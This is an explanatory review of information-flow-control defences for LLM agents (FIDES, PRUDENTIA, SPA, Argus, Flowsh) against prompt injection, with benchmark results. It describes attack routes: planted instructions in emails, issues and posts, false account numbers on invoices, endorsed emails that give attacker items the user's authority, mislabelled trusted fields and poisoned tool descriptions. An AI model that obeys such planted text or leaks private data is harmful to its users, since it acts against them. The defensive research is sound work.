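Microsoft's FIDES applies information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, to the same problem. It labels data by trust and secrecy and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a trust label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from several pieces of data gets a combined label, written with the symbol ⊔:

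T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

A single untrusted source makes the combined result untrusted. The secrecy label lists the people who may read the data, and a combined label keeps only the people on every list. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one email and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

The planner's context, meaning everything it has read so far, has a label too. Once the planner reads one untrusted sentence, all its later decisions count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding a tool result in a variable whenever showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can still open the variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted.

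The software checks tool calls against two policies:

- The trusted-action policy requires that the decision to make the call depend only on trusted data. The same applies to any argument that needs protection, such as an email's recipient.
- The permitted-flow policy requires that everyone who would receive the data is already allowed to read it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the trusted-action policy to tools with important effects, such as changing a password. A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two policies.

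Suppose the email assistant's owner asks it to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to their manager.

| Step | What the planner sees | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the three emails | The name of a variable | Untrusted, readable by the owner and whoever else received all three |
| Have the second model summarise them | The name of another variable | The same, because the summary comes from the emails |
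| Send the summary to the manager | A confirmation | Decision and recipient trusted, text of the summary untrusted |

The last step satisfies the trusted-action policy because the owner's request determined both the action and the recipient. The summary can be untrusted because the policy doesn't protect that argument. If one of the emails contains an instruction to write to a stranger, the planner never reads it.

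If the planner opened the emails and wrote the summary itself, its context would become untrusted and the same step would fail the trusted-action policy. The permitted-flow policy would still allow the message if the manager had received all three emails. A hijacked planner could then send the manager nonsense but could not leak anything the manager wasn't allowed to read. If the manager had not received one of the emails, the software would block the message or ask the owner to approve it.

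Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, because the planner could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. With the policies on, no attack succeeded. The same policies also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but they cut its completion rate on chat-workspace tasks from 93.3% to 20%, while FIDES completed 47.6% of those tasks under them. Hiding the data therefore mainly helped the agent complete tasks under the policies. On the travel tasks, however, GPT-4o handled variables poorly, and FIDES completed 41%, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent.

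### When the next step depends on the text

The summary task is easy to protect because the agent makes the same three calls whatever the emails contain. In a data-dependent task, the right sequence of calls depends on what the data contains. For example, when the owner says "check my email for a meeting request and put it in my calendar", the agent should create an event only if it finds a request.

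FIDES can handle this case by having the second model read the emails and give the planner only a yes or no on whether they contain a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the planner has the second model put the date and time in a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can reasonably allow this, since one bit of information is unlikely to hold a prompt injection. An attacker can still cause a false "yes" and choose the time of the meeting, but cannot turn the request into a bank transfer.

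A yes-or-no answer is not enough if the owner says "do the tasks in Julia's email", because the email determines which tools the agent needs. A longer list of permitted answers would help if the owner could predict the tasks. Otherwise the planner has to read the email. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, including over 40% of those in the bank and the chat workspace. Many of FIDES's failures on banking tasks were intended, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the software cannot distinguish from a prompt injection.

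The planner's choices can also reveal private information. If an agent contacts a lawyer only when the inbox mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees it do so learns about the lawsuit, even if the message is empty. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or sends, but not what an observer can infer from its actions. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would prevent the agent from doing too many ordinary tasks.

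### Counting the approvals

Earlier studies had found that designs like these completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than undefended agents. Kolluri and colleagues call this comparison misleading because the studies let the undefended agents act freely, whereas real products often ask a person to approve important actions. They propose measuring autonomy directly, as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals (TCR@k). TCR@0 is the share it completes with no approvals. They also count the total approvals across all completed tasks.

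A comparison on AgentDojo, run without attacks, covered four designs. The first, an ordinary agent, asks for approval before every consequential action. The second adds labels and asks only when an action fails the policies. The third is FIDES. The fourth, PRUDENTIA, tells FIDES's planner about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning, and requires it to explain why it needs a variable before opening it.

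| Design | Completed without approval, o3-mini | Completed with unlimited approvals, o3-mini | Approvals, o3-mini | Completed without approval, GPT-5 | Approvals, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Labels added | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 | 72.7% | 7.3 |

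The rise from 24.3% to 35.5% is the clearest evidence that labels help, because the agent did exactly the same work in both cases. The labels only showed that some approvals were unnecessary. The later gains came from changing how the agent planned, which doesn't suit every model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed only 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES.

With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA also cost about 4 to 10 times as much per task as the labelled ordinary agent, depending on the environment, though the average never exceeded 6.3 US cents. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost. They also point out that labels can replace approvals only as a protection against attacks. A planner that misunderstands its user can make a mistake in a fully trusted context, and the policies will allow it.

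### The zero on WASP

Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit where attackers have planted text in issues and posts. Across four models and the two sites, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases but never diverted PRUDENTIA. The ordinary agent needed an average of 1 to 3.65 approvals per task, while PRUDENTIA needed none. With every model on both sites, PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, partly because the attackers' text often confused the ordinary agent.

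The agent only had to post comments that the user had asked for and upvote posts, and neither task depends on what a post says. PRUDENTIA put variables in place of everything the site's users had written but left the buttons and text boxes visible, so the planner could find the upvote button without reading any of that text.

The zero therefore follows from the design, as Kolluri and colleagues say they expected. The planner never received the attacks, as long as the labels correctly separate what users wrote from what the website supplies. The result provides very little evidence about an agent that has to write a sensible reply to a post, because its planner, or a second model whose words it publishes, would have to read the post first.

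### One endorsement or ten approvals

For data-dependent tasks, PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. PRUDENTIA then relabels the data as trusted, so the planner can read it without making its context untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner opens the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions, whereas endorsing the email lets the agent do them all after a single question.

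If the email is legitimate, endorsing it is clearly better because it saves the user nine interruptions and reduces approval fatigue. But if an attacker wrote the email or added an eleventh item to it, the endorsement gives the attacker's instructions the same authority as the user's own. The agent could then carry out the extra item without asking, and nothing limits the damage to the kind of task the user had in mind.

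The endorsement can also remove the protection for private data. A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two policies, and after the endorsement it satisfies the trusted-action policy. The agent could then follow instructions in the endorsed message to email confidential files to a stranger, even though the permitted-flow policy alone would have stopped it. An owner could require both policies for sending data, but this would require more approvals.

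Ten separate approvals would give the user another chance to notice the harmful action, since it would appear as its own request. But people in the earlier experiments caught only 13.6% to 59.6% of such requests. Reading one email carefully might work better, particularly if the harmful item is obvious. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often their agents would have needed a person and assumed that this person would stop any harmful action, so their results don't show which is safer.

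They decided against a similar shortcut for secrecy, in which the user would declare private data safe to share, because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They considered it better to approve individual actions. The same reasoning seems to apply to endorsement. A user may be happy for an agent to take meeting times from a colleague's email but not bank details, and can't make that distinction when asked a single question about the whole email.

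### Tasks lost to strict rules

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a stricter design. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and the software checks every possible flow of data in it. If any step breaks a policy, nothing runs and the planner gets no second try. With a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without flow control and 29.0% with it. The software rejected about 53% of plans, usually because they passed data from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted data.

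Adding flow control reduced successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none. The benefit was small because AgentDojo's attacks are mostly planted instructions, which a planner that finishes before any tool runs already ignores. Flow control matters more when an attacker supplies a false value instead of an instruction.

SPA loses some tasks because it applies the same label requirement to every argument of a tool call. The email assistant therefore could not send its manager an untrusted summary, even though the owner chose the recipient. FIDES can require a trusted recipient and still accept untrusted text. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as one way to recover some of the lost tasks.

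SPA does help with notes that one session leaves for another. It keeps the original labels on stored results and shows later planners a description of each one, such as "invoice details", instead of its content. An instruction in a web page read on Monday therefore can't reach Tuesday's planner through the notes. In a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, later plans retrieved the earlier results they needed about 90% of the time when those results existed. Task completion showed a similar drop with flow control, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

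### False facts, wrong labels and dishonest tools

Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice. The attack works without a hidden instruction because the user already wants to pay the invoice. Flow control can stop this payment by requiring a trusted account number, but it would also stop payment of an honest invoice from a new supplier, because both account numbers would be labeled as coming from outside.

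A false statement can also do harm without triggering any policy. In the summary example, one email could make the second model leave out a missed deadline. The agent would still send the summary, and the manager would act on it. Costa and colleagues mention a stricter policy that requires trusted text, but no summary of outside emails could satisfy it. FIDES also treats answers to the user as harmless by default, so its policies don't apply to them.

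All these designs rely on correct labels. In AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but the owner of a real agent doesn't have a list of the places where attackers will write. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, which was labelled as trusted, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description, and no policy blocked the change. A stranger who can send money to the account can also choose the amount, so in a real bank that field might need to be labelled as untrusted.

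FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA also assume that tools are trustworthy, so they do not address poisoned tool descriptions. SPA has an optional mode that does, in which the planner writes its own descriptions of the tools it needs and the software looks for installed tools that match. This keeps an attacker's descriptions away from the planner, but about three-quarters of runs failed because the software found no match. The completion rate fell to 14.1% without flow control and 6.7% with it.

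### In products and in the operating system

FIDES has moved beyond research. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use it in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for other agents, including one based on GitHub's command-line coding assistant. In one of its scenarios, a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one, hoping the agent will post it as a comment. The comment would fail both policies, because the request is untrusted and the public isn't allowed to read the private repository.

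Agents that use a shell, a program that runs typed commands, are harder to control. One command can start other programs, open hundreds of files and contact several servers, and software often can't determine the command's effects in advance. Two systems from November 2026 therefore monitor these effects from within the operating system.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Argus, which attaches to an existing agent without changes to its code. CaMeL, by contrast, would require a company to rebuild the part of its agent that runs the tools. Argus works out what the user's task should involve, compares this with what the agent's programs do, and stops only the offending program so that the agent can continue. It is easier to adopt than the label-based designs, but it has to judge whether an action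 fits the task, and it misses some attacks. Across four models it blocked 74.1% of attacks on average, ranging from 61.1% to 100%, and the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses labels instead. It runs each command in a sandbox and records every file the command opens and every server it contacts. The command's label combines the labels of those files and servers with the label of the agent's context. File changes go into a temporary layer, and Flowsh applies them only after checking the policies or getting the user's approval. It checks network requests before they leave, because it can't take back data that a server has received. Labels stay attached to files across sessions.

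The tests ran GPT-6.2 Sol on a set of office tasks and a set of technical shell tasks, and compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval of every call it couldn't guarantee to be safe. On office tasks, Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the sandbox, but completed 88.2% of runs, compared with 96.1%. On shell tasks, it needed 0.4 approvals, compared with 9.7, but completed 67.8% of runs, compared with 77.5%. Runs with Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first approval request the user would have seen was for the attack itself. That should help people take such requests seriously, although the tests used an ideal approver who was never wrong.

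Flowsh's developers also tested it with nobody available to approve anything, under the harsh assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes after receiving the planted text. All 51 attacks succeeded in the permissive sandbox, and none of the 40 against Flowsh did. This guarantee also depends on the labels. The shell tests treated package repositories, from which programmers download other people's code, as trusted, although strangers can publish on some of them. Flowsh can also be too cautious, because it counts a file as an influence even if a command only opens it.

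Without approvals, Flowsh completed 58.8% of the office runs. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public information, but only 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and private data. Kim and colleagues report that it completed 21 of those 27 with a person to approve the blocked actions.
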